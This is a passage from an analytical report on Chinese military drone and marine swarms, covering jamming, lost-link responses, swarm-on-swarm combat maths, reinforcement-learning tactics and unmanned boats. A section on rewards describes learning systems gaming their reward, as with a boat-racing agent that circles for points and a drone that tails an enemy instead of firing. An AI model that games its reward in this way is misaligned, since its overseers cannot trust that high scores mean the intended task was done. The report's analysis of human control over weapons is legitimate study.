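But the little spectrum that jamming leaves usable could also carry an officer's approval. If her link drops from 2 million bits per second to 40,000, she loses the video. A still picture of 200,000 bits would reach her in five seconds, and her yes or no would return in a fraction of a second. If she is out of direct range, drones that can still communicate with each other might relay both messages. So anyone who argues that a little spectrum is enough to keep a swarm together has to explain why it would not be enough to get an officer's approval.

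The links between drones can fail too. PLA specialists, including He Ming, lead author of the bird-flock review, have studied this from the defender's side. Liu Qiang, He Ming and colleagues (2019), in *无人机“蜂群”的蜂拥涌现行为识别与抑制机理* ("Identifying and suppressing emergent flocking in drone swarms"), modeled how interference makes flocking break down, and simulated the effects of its strength and timing. *Influence Mechanism and Evaluation of Communication Models for Unmanned Swarm Cooperation* compares five common swarm algorithms in a detailed network simulation. Delays left the drones acting on old information, and lost messages left them without information about their neighbors. Some algorithms performed much better than others under these conditions. A swarm can also cause these delays and losses itself, because its drones share the same frequencies.

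### Repairing the link

Much of the technical work responds to jamming by protecting communications. The 2025 Chinese review *Interference management for UAV swarms* covers electromagnetic interference, sensor errors and changes in the environment. It lists ten kinds of countermeasure (four in communication, four in sensing and two in control), including changing frequencies, authenticating commands, combining different sensors and replanning a route around an obstacle or a source of interference. None of the ten involves giving a drone the authority to choose a target. This omission is unsurprising because the review names mainly civilian uses, but it shows that engineers can discuss jamming at length without raising the question of whether drones should have that authority.

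Research on jamming uses terms about autonomy and control that can be misread as referring to the use of weapons. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) calls for "autonomous decision-making capabilities" in defenses for the radio link. According to SpaceWar, a team at Harbin Engineering University uses autonomous decisions to allocate radio frequencies within a swarm when information about the interference is incomplete. Gan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms*, propose moving "control authority" from one drone to another when drones fail. In a paper about network design, this most likely means authority to manage the network rather than to order a strike.

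Other Chinese engineers hope to make the links much harder to jam. The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026) reports that a team led by Li Fukai of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology wants to combine artificial intelligence with the physics of radio waves to make communications faster and more resilient. If they succeed, the case for letting a swarm act without its operator becomes weaker.

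DroneXL describes fiber-optic drones in Ukraine that trail 10 to 20 kilometers of cable, so the operator keeps control under any amount of radio jamming. This works for a single drone at short range, but cables would be hard to use with 200 drones that cross paths, or on a flight across the Taiwan Strait.

### Four responses to a lost link

What a drone does after losing contact depends on what its designers and commander decided before launch. They have four main options, which also apply to underwater vehicles that lose radio contact without any jamming.

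| Response | What a person still decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Every strike | The enemy can end an attack by jamming it |
| Wait for contact | Every strike, if contact returns in time | The drone uses up its fuel or battery and may be shot down |
| Go on to an approved target | Which target to attack, but not whether to cancel | The target or its surroundings may have changed |
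| Choose a new target | Only the rules set before launch | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Waiting for the jamming to stop is technically easy. In the Atlas demonstration, some drones already circled in reserve until the swarm needed them to replace losses. But a drone with an hour's endurance that has flown 20 minutes from its base needs another 20 to return, so it can wait at most 20 minutes, and an enemy can outlast it by jamming for half an hour.

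When jamming cuts its link, a drone can continue to a target that an officer has already approved. This works well against a radar station or a bridge, because the drone only needs to find the target again. The officer can no longer call off the strike if an ambulance stops beside the radar. That is a real loss of control, though artillery crews accept a similar one once they have fired a shell.

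It works less well against a vehicle. After two minutes, a launcher driving at 30 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within one kilometer of its starting point, an area of about three square kilometers. After ten minutes, the radius is five kilometers and the area about 79 square kilometers. If the drone finds a similar launcher in that area, it may not be the approved one. The longer the drone has been searching, the closer "going on" comes to choosing a new target.

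A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is working on this kind of pursuit. According to DroneXL, the team's software lets a swarm that has lost communications and sight of its target continue the chase by inferring the target's position from the terrain, its movements and earlier sightings. In May 2026 the team reported a 100 percent kill rate, but only in simulation, where the researchers control how the target behaves and how well the sensors work. The reported result covers only pursuit, not who chose the target or how the drones would confirm that the vehicle they found was the one they had lost.

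A person has the least to decide when the drones choose a new target themselves. She can define what counts as a target and where the drones may attack, but she cannot look at the object they find. With the recognition software in the earlier example, about half the attacks would hit the wrong thing, and jamming would have cut off the officer who could have checked.

A commander could combine responses in one mission, ordering the drones to continue against fixed radars, wait when searching for launchers, and return when their batteries run low. These orders depend on the drones detecting that they have lost contact. If an enemy deceives a drone with a false position or a forged order, the drone may act as if its link were working and begin none of the four responses.

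### The missing premise

Jamming gives an army good reason to want drones that can fly, navigate and cooperate without an operator. Even a drone that only returns to base when it loses contact has to navigate on its own. But jamming justifies autonomous target selection only if one also assumes that it is better for a cut-off swarm to attack targets nobody has approved than to leave them alone.

There are military reasons to believe this. A mobile launcher may fire before operators regain contact with the drones, and if drones always turn back when jammed, a jammer becomes a cheap defense against an expensive attack. These reasons are strongest for dangerous targets that move often and appear only after the drones have launched, and weak for bases, bridges and radar stations, which an officer can approve as targets in advance.

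Jamming also gives a reason to doubt the argument for autonomy. If drones choose their own targets when they lose contact, the enemy can decide when the officer loses control over them. An enemy could switch on a jammer and put out decoys, and the officer would be unable to redirect the swarm. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the value of the targets, the number of civilians nearby and the quality of the recognition software, none of which can be determined by testing how well the radios resist jamming.

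Some Chinese authors supply the premise, at least in part. The designers of the munitions that attack without communications build it into their simulation. In *PLA Daily*, Zhang Long and colleagues come close to it. They want units that cannot communicate to rank threats by preloaded rules, which is most of what choosing targets involves, although they would keep the units within set limits. Zhang Wei's swarms that "call the shots themselves" would have the most autonomy, but he presents this as a goal and does not derive it from jamming. The CETC engineers who want loitering munitions to attack on their own also have a different reason, to make full use of large numbers.

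Other writers do not go as far. Xiang claims autonomy only for flight planning and searching. Wu Minwen, an NUDT professor whom Ditter quotes, wants algorithms to process large amounts of information but worries that an opponent will decipher them. He proposes stronger encryption, with different codes for different parts of a large swarm, which leaves open who approves a strike.

Zhang and Wang, whose Syrian example best illustrates the problem of jamming, conclude that a swarm should have no central controller. This follows reasonably well from their worry about broken links. They also predict that intelligent swarms will complete a closed loop of reconnaissance, countermeasures, strike and assessment. Their view of the human role is harder to determine, because they don't mention an officer anywhere in that loop or argue that the swarm should work without one.

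## Swarm against swarm and tactics learned by machine

Speed is another argument for autonomy, and it is strongest when the enemy is also a swarm. Chinese engineers are preparing for such fights. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, has the stated goal of "using swarms to counter swarms" when drones attack in numbers that overwhelm ordinary air defenses. Ditter finds that recent Chinese journal articles discuss armed drone swarms as counter-swarm weapons, alongside lasers, microwave weapons and conventional air-defense munitions.

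### Twenty-five seconds

If two swarms of 100 drones each start 1.5 kilometers apart and both fly toward each other at 30 meters per second, they meet in 25 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge a target can judge two of the 100 enemy drones in that time. Judging all of them would take almost 17 minutes. Once the swarms meet, the drones fly past each other, turn and pick new opponents, and each choice is out of date within seconds. According to the speed argument, machines have to make these decisions because an army that requires an officer to approve every shot will lose to one that lets its drones fire without approval.

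This is convincing for decisions inside the fight, such as which drone to chase and when to turn. But the calculation starts when the swarms are already 1.5 kilometers apart. In a 2024 article that Ditter summarizes, Xie Weipeng and colleagues propose to start tracking an enemy swarm more than 200 kilometers from its target and to send armed drones against it when it is between 50 and 5 kilometers away. A swarm flying at 30 meters per second takes 25 minutes to cross that zone. An officer could use the time to check that the approaching objects are enemy drones and then approve an attack on all of them at once.

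She won't have that time if the drones take off nearby or fly too low for radar to find them early, and an attacker will try to do both. She could still give permission beforehand, for example to attack any small drone that enters a certain area without identifying itself. A person can therefore approve the fight even if it moves too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

### The square law of attrition

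A few seconds matter so much because losses in such a fight feed on themselves. A swarm that loses drones has fewer left to shoot back, so it loses the next ones faster. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this effect mathematically during the First World War. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of drones on each side, and each drone destroys *k* opponents per second, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*

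Under these equations, *A*² and *B*² both fall at the rate 2*kAB*, so the difference between them stays the same until one side is gone. If 200 drones fight 100 equally effective ones, the difference is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. When the smaller swarm has no drones left, the larger one has √30,000, or about 173, and has lost about 27.

| Battle | Drones left at the end |
|---|---|
| 200 against 100 | 173 of the 200 |
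| 200 against 100, then against another 100 | 141 of the 200 |
| 200 against 100 that each destroy opponents four times as fast | None on either side |
| 100 against 100, with one side holding fire for ten seconds | 60 of the side that fired first |

In the second battle, each side has 200 drones, but one side sends them in two halves and loses them all. The last battle starts with 100 drones on each side and assumes that each drone destroys one opponent every 50 seconds on average. One side waits ten seconds for an officer's approval and loses 20 drones in that time, so its remaining 80 have to fight 100 and are heavily defeated. That side would avoid the delay and the resulting disadvantage if the officer gave permission before the swarms came into range.

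The law fits drones that carry guns or several missiles much better than drones that destroy themselves on impact. If every drone has to ram its opponent and always succeeds, each attack destroys one drone on each side, so a swarm of 200 fighting a swarm of 100 has 100 drones left instead of 173. The larger swarm still has an advantage, but that advantage no longer grows with the square of its size.

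Lanchester's equations also assume that every drone can reach every opponent and that no shots are wasted. If 200 drones each choose one of 100 opponents at random, about 13 opponents will have no attacker, while others will have several. A swarm needs a good way to assign targets to avoid this waste. Drones also run out of ammunition, and the equations don't apply to a microwave weapon that disables a dozen drones at once.

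### Wu Minwen's case for algorithms

Wu Minwen, the NUDT professor who wants to encrypt a swarm's algorithms, also sees large numbers as a major advantage of swarms. In a December 2020 text that Ditter summarizes, he writes that a swarm of thousands or tens of thousands of drones could lose hundreds without any effect on its fighting ability. He adds that a swarm can mix drones of different sizes for different missions. He sees another advantage in "algorithmization", which means using algorithms and microprocessors to process large amounts of information. He expects this to give swarms abilities beyond those of a human operator.

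Wu is right about the amount of information. If each of 100 drones reports the positions of 100 opponents once a second, the swarm produces 10,000 reports a second, more than any staff could read. But processing reports is different from deciding whether to attack. Wu's example of successful algorithmization is US Naval Research Laboratory software that helps long-endurance drones maneuver and stay in the air longer, which involves no targets. His argument therefore supports automating the calculations in a swarm battle but does not settle who authorizes the battle.

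Wu fears that opponents will decipher the algorithms, but his remedy only partly addresses this. Encryption protects radio messages and stored software, but an enemy can also learn by watching the drones fly. If the drones always attack the nearest opponent, the enemy can send a cheap decoy ahead of its other aircraft. An enemy that captures a drone could study its behavior in a laboratory and practice against it.

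### How drones learn tactics together

Engineers used to write a swarm's tactics as rules. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review, describes the swarms of 2010 to 2020 as adapting poorly to changing conditions and places the shift to learned strategies in 2020. The usual method for a group is multi-agent reinforcement learning. Simulated drones fight many practice battles and receive points for their actions, and the software adjusts itself to make the moves that earned points more likely.

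*DRG-MAPPO*, by Liu Junlin, Gao and colleagues (2026) at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes such a system in detail. The simulated aircraft carry radar and missiles, which makes them more like uncrewed fighters than the small drones on CETC's trucks. Each aircraft has only a partial view of the battle. It has data on its own position, speed and remaining missiles, and measurements of its teammates, the enemies it has detected and any incoming missiles. It uses this information to choose one of 12 commands, which include turning, climbing, dodging a missile and firing one.

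The points for each aircraft *i* come from four sources:

*r*ᵢ = *r*(team) + *α* *r*(pointing) + *β* *r*(missile) + *r*(boundary)

The whole team shares the first term, so every member gains when the team wins or destroys an enemy and loses when a teammate goes down. The other terms are individual. An aircraft earns points for flying toward a nearby enemy and loses points when a missile gets close to it or when it leaves the battle area.

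When drones share points, a tactic that harms one of them can still be worthwhile for the team. Suppose destroying an enemy earns the team 10 points and losing a drone costs 4. If two drones attack head-on, they have a 60 percent chance of destroying the enemy, and each has a 10 percent chance of being lost, so the team can expect 5.2 points. If one drone acts as bait, the chance of destroying the enemy rises to 90 percent, but the bait has a 60 percent chance of being lost, so the team can expect 6.6 points. A drone that earned points only for its own survival would never act as bait, but drones that share points will probably learn to use bait after enough practice battles, without being told to.

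During training, a second program called the critic receives the state of the entire battle and estimates how many more points the team can expect. When a move leads to a better result than the critic estimated, the software makes that move more likely in similar situations, but only by a limited amount in each round. With a limit of 20 percent, for example, if the software chose a move 10 percent of the time, it stops raising that share for the round once it reaches 12 percent. After training, engineers remove the critic, and each aircraft has to act on its own partial view of the battle.

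Liu Junlin and colleagues add a layer that gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, for a fixed time so that it doesn't switch back and forth. They write that the aircraft act "relying strictly on local observations", but their formula for choosing roles also includes the state of the whole battle and a summary of what the team knows. A real swarm would need working radio links to supply this information, or engineers would have to find a substitute. The system won 87 percent of its simulated battles, more than the other learning methods they compared it with.

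### Experiments at the military universities

The PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an has tested learned tactics on larger teams. *Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV Based on Dynamic Target Assignment* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates contests between equal teams of three, six, nine and 12 fixed-wing drones. The five researchers list a numbered PLA unit among their affiliations.

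Large teams are difficult for learning methods because each added drone multiplies the possible combinations of moves. If 12 drones each choose among 12 commands, there are almost nine trillion combinations at every step. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by first pairing each drone with one opponent, so the learning software only has to learn duels. In each duel, it predicts the opponent's path and picks a maneuver, while another program keeps the aircraft stable. The researchers report high win rates at all four team sizes, though their abstract gives no percentages. Dividing a battle into duels may miss tactics that need two drones against one opponent, such as using one drone as bait.

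At the same university, Liu Wujun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UAV Swarm Interception Strategy Based on Temporal Memory MADDPG*, trained a swarm to intercept drones that maneuver to escape. Their software stores past observations so it can predict where a target is heading, whereas earlier software of this type reacted only to the current situation. The drones earn points for getting closer to the target and for completing the interception, and lose points for unwanted behavior. The method did better than two older ones in simulation, but the abstract again gives no win rates.

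The pursuit software from Northwestern Polytechnical University that scored a perfect kill rate in simulation also relies on memory. In *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), each drone builds its own map of how nearby drones, moving targets and search areas relate to one another. The memory helps the drone decide consistently when its observations are interrupted. The software also learns which messages matter most when the links between drones are weak or keep breaking. DroneXL describes a swarm that keeps hunting after its communications are cut, but this method is more modest because it uses whatever links remain.

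*UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Shi and Zhou, 2026) covers formations that fight with long-range missiles. A missile may hit long after the decision that made the hit possible, so the software has trouble learning which decision led to the hit. The paper's method spreads the points from the outcome over the earlier moves that contributed to it. Formations using the method won more than 75 percent of their battles.

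These percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because each team used its own simulator and opponents. A program that wins 75 percent of its battles against a good opponent may be better than one that wins 87 percent against a poor one. All reported results come from simulated battles. NUDT's 200-drone swarm trained in simulators and in real flights, but no published account describes it fighting another swarm.

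### Hawks and pigeons

The best-known Chinese work on drones fighting drones drew wide attention when the Wall Street Journal reported on it on 24 January 2026. CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026) says the article examines drone and robot swarms inspired by animal behavior. DroneXL (2026) repeated the article's most striking result, writing that drones modeled on hawks had defeated drones modeled on doves in 5.3 seconds in "controlled testing" at Beihang University. The Trumpet's *China trains drones to fight like animals* adds that the test was a simulation with five drones on each side.

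The 5.3 seconds mean little without the drones' starting distance. At a closing speed of 60 meters per second, two groups that start 318 meters apart meet after 5.3 seconds. Starting them closer together would make the fight shorter.

Beihang University's own publications describe tactics that engineers designed and show little sign of the training reported in the headlines. *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), a Beihang patent filing that names Duan Haibin as an inventor, describes a blue team that searches for and attacks a red team's base while the red team tries to intercept it. The example uses 50 drones and ran on an ordinary computer. The program lists the strategies open to each side, works out the payoff for every combination, and calculates how often each side should use each strategy.

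Such a "mixed strategy" partly answers Wu's fear. Suppose attackers can come in high or low, and a defending swarm stops 80 percent of them if it guards the right height and 20 percent if it guards the wrong one. If the swarm always guards the high approach, an enemy that learns this will come in low and lose only 20 percent. If the swarm chooses at random, with equal chances, it stops half the attackers on average whichever way they come. The enemy gains nothing from knowing the method, as long as it can't predict the individual choices.

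In *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), the defending drones copy the way hawks hunt. The attackers, which are trying to reach a target and not only to escape, copy the way pigeons fly home in a group. The researchers calculate the positions from which the defenders can intercept the attackers in time, and report more wins and captures than with earlier methods. *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (2024) divides a larger fight among groups of drones. It includes a proof that the game has a "saddle point", a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The supporting tests were simulations.

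None of the three abstracts mentions reinforcement learning or the 5.3-second result, so the Journal may have drawn on other work at Beihang. Whether a tactic is designed or learned matters for control, because an engineer can read a designed rule and explain to an officer what the drones will do under it, but usually has to run a learned tactic to find out what it does.

Swarms can also be trained against an opponent that learns, which should make their tactics harder to exploit. *UC-PSRO* (2026) tested this with a simulated swarm attacking a defended target at sea. The researchers trained one swarm against a learning opponent and another against only a scripted one, then trained a new opponent to beat each swarm. They found no measurable benefit from training against the learning opponent. The new opponents could exploit almost no weakness in either swarm, but the researchers could give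 them only limited training, so the experiment doesn't show how a better-equipped enemy would do.

### From the simulator to the air

Machine learning needs far more battles than any air force could fly. A simulator can supply them, and faster computing has greatly reduced the time this takes. *Parallelized Simulation Platform for Multi-UAV Aerial Confrontation with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), published in the journal of the PLA's Army Engineering University, reports that running many battles at once on graphics processors cut training time to one-fiftieth.

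However, the software learns to win in the simulator, so it also learns whatever the simulator gets wrong. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026), who both also worked on the contests with up to 12 drones a side, trained a program to fight with a simulated F-16. They then put it in charge of four other types of aircraft without retraining it. It won 45.5 percent of its battles on average, even though the researchers had adapted the flight controller to each aircraft. The test changed only the aircraft type, not the simulator's physics. A real flight also adds wind, worn parts, faulty sensors, radio delays and an enemy whose behavior nobody programmed.

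Changes in conditions can also affect a learned swarm in surprising ways. *UC-PSRO* randomly cut communication links between the drones during training so that the swarm would learn to manage without them. In later tests, the swarm succeeded more often as more links were cut. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, and a commander could reasonably have expected the opposite.

Outside China, air combat software trained by machine learning has been tested in real aircraft, not only in simulators. In 2023 DARPA had such software fly a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The dogfights were one-on-one and followed a long series of test flights.

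### Rewards and tactics nobody intended

A learning program is trained to maximize points, which only approximate what its designers want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

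The reward in *DRG-MAPPO* for flying toward an enemy shows how this could happen in air combat. The formula is

*r*(pointing) = (1 − *θ*/π) × e^(−*d*/*D*)

where *θ* is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the nearest enemy, *d* is the distance to that enemy, and *D* is the maximum range for an attack. An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy from a tenth of the maximum range gets about 0.9 at every step. Suppose the designers multiply this by 0.1 and give 10 points for destroying an enemy. If later points count as much as earlier ones, an aircraft that follows the enemy for 111 steps without firing earns as much as one that shoots it down. The weights in this example are invented, and a large enough reward for winning would remove the temptation. But somebody has to notice the problem first.

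Liu Junlin and colleagues give the software no points for focusing fire, meaning that several aircraft attack the same enemy. They want to avoid overcomplicating the reward and let such teamwork emerge from training. It does emerge, which is not entirely surprising because they also give the software a separate target-ranking exercise designed to encourage focused fire.

*Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, describes complicated reward design as a weakness of existing methods and uses a sparse reward instead. A sparse reward gives points for few things besides the result, so drones have fewer ways to collect points without winning. It also gives them more freedom in how they win. If the simulated enemy never fires toward a town, for example, the drones may learn to fight above the town. The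 designers would see only a good win rate unless they watched the battles or had subtracted points for endangering people on the ground.

A fixed boundary outside the learned software would protect the town more reliably than a penalty. Chinese researchers have worked on combining rules with learning, and Liu Wujun and colleagues cite a 2023 article in NUDT's journal on training combat swarms under constraints of this combined kind.

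Testing offers some protection too, provided the software stops changing before the test. A swarm that kept learning during a war could develop tactics that no tester had seen. CETC lists such learning among the abilities China still lacks, and China objects at the United Nations to weapons that evolve in this way.

### When there is a crew in the target

When drones fight drones, a mistake usually destroys only equipment. If software misidentifies a friendly drone the size of a Feidao-5, the army loses about $10,000. Many people who would never let a machine choose a human target could accept that risk, because a swarm that waits can lose quickly. Fights between swarms are therefore the strongest case for letting machines decide at their own speed, but they are a poor precedent for attacks on crewed targets, where there may be more time to decide or a mistake may kill people.

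When the target is a warship, an officer usually has ample time to confirm what it is and approve the attack. A swarm flying at 30 meters per second needs about 11 minutes to reach a ship 20 kilometers away. The drones may still have to evade the ship's guns faster than a person could direct them, but they can do that without selecting the target themselves.

A crewed fighter is the difficult case because it leaves even less time than a drone does. If it flies toward a swarm at 250 meters per second, the two close the 1.5 kilometers between them in just over five seconds. An enemy pilot is a lawful target in war, and there is good reason for a swarm protecting troops from an air attack to fire quickly. If the fighter threatens only the drones, holding fire means losing some drones, while firing at the wrong aircraft may kill a friendly pilot or the passengers of a civilian plane. Time is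 equally short in both situations, so the shortage alone can't determine whether the drones should fire.

Armies have already faced this problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. It was built to react fast enough to stop missiles, and its crew had very little time to question the classification.

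The learning software described here is even less suited to distinguishing crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones. *DRG-MAPPO* represents each enemy by seven measurements, including distance, direction and relative speed, but not whether anyone is on board. Sun and Tan's simulator models American aircraft that normally carry a pilot, including the F-15 and F-22. This is weak evidence that they are preparing attacks on pilots, because flight models of well-known fighters are convenient for research. But tactics learned in such a simulator would treat a crewed F-16 and an uncrewed one the same way.

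An army also cannot count on meeting crewed and uncrewed aircraft separately. In a 2023 article that Ditter cites, Wu expects uncrewed forces to fight alongside crewed ones, sharing reconnaissance and strikes. A swarm permitted to attack everything in a group of enemy drones might therefore encounter a crewed aircraft leading them.

An officer could give the swarm a narrower permission to attack only flying objects with a wingspan under three meters and a speed below 40 meters per second. This would exclude fighters, which cannot normally stay in the air at that speed, and helicopters and light aircraft, which are too large. The swarm could then fight small drones without waiting, though its drones would have to measure size reliably, and the enemy could exploit the rule by building bigger drones.

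The officer's permission to fight also needs an end point. If 200 drones defeat 100 and 173 survive, the survivors may still have fuel and ammunition when they then detect trucks. The officer approved a fight against drones, which did not include attacking trucks with people in them.

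## Swarms of boats and underwater vehicles

An officer usually has time to approve an attack on a ship, so the harder problem at sea is staying in contact with the swarm, especially when its vehicles are underwater.

### Radio above the surface, sound below it

Robot boats use radio and satellites, as aircraft do, but their antennas sit close to the water. Rough seas shorten a boat's radio range, and large or widely spread groups are hard to network, according to *Development and Key Technologies of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Qiu, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a review led by a weapons specialist at China's Naval Research Institute. Because the earth curves, two boats with antennas two meters above the water lose direct contact at about 12 kilometers. A drone relaying their signals from a height of 100 meters can reach each boat from about 47 kilometers away.

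Seawater absorbs ordinary radio waves within a few meters, and even in clear water, light signals fade within tens of meters. Over longer distances, underwater vehicles mostly use sound, which carries very little data and travels through water at about 1,500 meters per second, 200,000 times slower than radio. The table shows, using typical values, how long a compressed 200,000-bit image would take to reach an operator. Real rates vary widely with depth, noise and equipment.

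| Link | Data rate | Travel time of the signal | Time until the whole picture arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 10 km | 2,000,000 bits per second | Almost none | 0.1 seconds |
| Sound, 1 km | 10,000 bits per second | 0.7 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Sound, 10 km | 1,000 bits per second | 6.7 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Sound, 50 km | 100 bits per second | 33 seconds | 34 minutes |

The 10-kilometer sound link is too slow for video. If 20 vehicles share it and each sends one picture, the last picture arrives after more than an hour.

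Slow underwater communication limits an officer's evidence more than her ability to give or refuse consent, because her answer is much easier to send than a picture. A vehicle could use 500 bits to report the type and position of a vessel it has found, along with the software's confidence. Over 10 kilometers, this description would arrive in about seven seconds, and her yes or no would take about as long to return. But she would have to rely on the software's label without seeing the vessel.

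*Cross-domain Collaborative Application and Technology Development of Maritime Unmanned Systems* lists a better link, from a foreign test in 2017. A vehicle more than 30 meters down exchanged data with an aircraft at 1,000 bytes per second or more, over more than 27 kilometers. At 1,000 bytes per second, the picture would take 25 seconds to send. A vehicle can also come up and use radio. Rising from 100 meters at half a meter per second would take a little over three minutes, about as long as sending the picture 10 kilometers by sound. Using sound or coming up to use radio can give the vehicle away, since an enemy can listen for the sound or spot an antenna.

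Qiu and colleagues conclude that weak communication makes it hard to know in real time what underwater vehicles are doing. This limits continuous supervision even in peacetime, whereas an aerial swarm usually loses contact because an enemy jams it.

### From 56 boats to "besiege and expel"

Yunzhou, a Zhuhai company also known as Oceanalpha, ran the best-known Chinese test of robot boats off the Wanshan islands in May 2018, using 56 boats. According to China Daily's *Drone boats perform as fleet amid Wanshan islands* (2018), the boats assembled quickly, kept formation, regrouped automatically, avoided obstacles and carried out tasks assigned along the way. The software was designed to keep the group working despite faults. C4ISRNET's *See China's massive robot boat swarm in action* (2018) shows the boats moving together around a crewed vessel.

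In its statement on the test, quoted in Zhao Lei's *Oceanalph puts on tech demo* (2018), the company spoke of huge potential in naval warfare. The National Interest's *Could Chinese Unmanned Boat Swarms Defend the South China Sea?* calls the test rudimentary and notes that the boats did not appear to carry weapons, though Yunzhou had already shown an armed boat in Beijing. Zhao and colleagues list the test items in their review of swarm testing, and none involves recognizing another vessel.

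China Daily described the 56 boats as a world record, ahead of an American test with 40. But The Defense Post's *China releases video of 56-boat drone swarm near Hong Kong* reports that 81 boats had performed together that February in a televised holiday show, also with Yunzhou's help, so the record may cover only technical drills. Zhao and colleagues list a smaller trial from 2018, in which four networked boats practiced surveying, anti-smuggling patrols and cleaning up pollution.

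*China's 'Shark Swarm' Tactics Could Be Used to Counter US Warships* (Duy Son, 2018) cites a *Global Times* report that Yunzhou was working with Chinese defense groups to develop the swarm for the military.

By 2021 Yunzhou had moved on to boats that confront other vessels. Global Times' *Unmanned high-speed vessel achieves breakthrough in dynamic cooperative confrontation technology* (2021) says the company's fast boat could intercept, besiege and expel "invasive targets". The newspaper links such boats to "rights protection", the Chinese term for enforcing the country's maritime claims. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Firm Develops Swarming Drones to "Besiege and Expel" Vessels* (2021) describes this as a step toward national security work for Yunzhou, whose boats had sampled water and performed in light shows. A trial of this kind can show whether boats can block a vessel, but not whether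 they would pick the right one, because the organizers decide beforehand who plays the intruder.

Wang Xiaoling, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interception Mission Planning of USV Swarms for Normally Distributed Targets*, assume that the defender knows roughly where vessels will appear, and place more boats where vessels are most likely. Suppose vessels cross a line at points that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five kilometers, and each of ten boats can block one kilometer. Packed side by side in the middle, the boats stop 68 percent of the vessels. Spread evenly over 20 kilometers, they stop about 48 percent. The paper also covers how the boats take up their positions, follow a target and withdraw together. It treats the place and time of a vessel's arrival as uncertain but takes for granted that the vessel is a target.

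The armed boats come mainly from the shipbuilding industry. Qiu and colleagues describe the JARI-USV, made by the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation, as a combat boat that can observe its surroundings and fire weapons. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the corporation showed a much larger related vessel, the Orca, which has three hulls and is about 58 meters long. A navy would probably own few ships of that size, and each has room for satellite antennas, so it could assign an officer to every one, while small boats create the pressure to have one person supervise dozens of vehicles.

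### 116 vehicles in a swimming pool

The underwater record dates from 29 August 2026 and got international attention in November. According to the *Shaanxi Daily* report *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* (2026) ("116 underwater vehicles sailing at once set a new Guinness World Record"), Northwestern Polytechnical University and a subsidiary of the company Xi'an Tianhe Defense Technology set it in an outdoor pool on the university's Xi'an campus. The 116 vehicles traveled more than 500 meters in 34 minutes, about a quarter of a meter per second. According to Zhao and colleagues, the largest group of underwater robots in the world in 2015 was a European one with 41 robots.

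Feng Li (2026) describes the vehicles in *西北工业大学116艘水下自主航行器实现同步编队航行 创吉尼斯世界纪录* ("Northwestern Polytechnical University's 116 underwater vehicles sail in formation, setting a Guinness record"). Each weighs 5.14 kilograms, is 61.5 centimeters long and runs on ordinary smartphone hardware. Each followed a preset route and used a camera to track its surroundings and keep its place in the formation. Nobody steered the vehicles. This is close to purely local reaction, in which people give instructions only before launch and cannot send a recall order afterward.

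The method is cheap and needs no link, but it depends on clear water, and in a murky coastal sea a camera may see only a meter or two. The vehicles also have to know where they are. Feng Li gives a navigation error of up to 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of the distance traveled, a vehicle could be 1.5 kilometers off after traveling its maximum range of 30 kilometers.

Neither Chinese report names a military user, a weapon or a military task. The *Shaanxi Daily* calls the record a breakthrough in *shizhan*, a word that normally means real combat but can loosely mean practical use. The university has long had close ties to the arms industry, and the team behind the vehicles works on detecting underwater targets. Olivier (2026), in *116 drones sous-marins chinois dans le grand bain, c'est un record*, writes that the demonstration interests armed forces as well as seabed specialists, and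 asks how the vehicles would cope at sea. The demonstration seems more likely to have shown a technology with military uses than to have tested a military swarm.

### What naval researchers propose

Xie, Tao and colleagues, who work at a warship design center in Wuhan and at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, wrote in 2021 that marine swarms were moving from concept to practical use. Their paper, *Research advances in the development status and key technology…*, reviews air, surface, underwater and mixed swarms and names six key technologies: self-organizing communication, shared awareness of the situation, task assignment, route planning, formation control and virtual testing.

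Their list of demonstrations with mixed types of vehicle shows that this work was at an early stage. All 11 were foreign, and seven mainly tested whether the vehicles could communicate or pass on data. Most involved only a few vehicles. The closest to combat was a French demonstration in 2017, in which three kinds of unmanned system together detected, identified, intercepted and destroyed a small enemy boat. It took place under a command system, but the entry does not specify what the operators decided.

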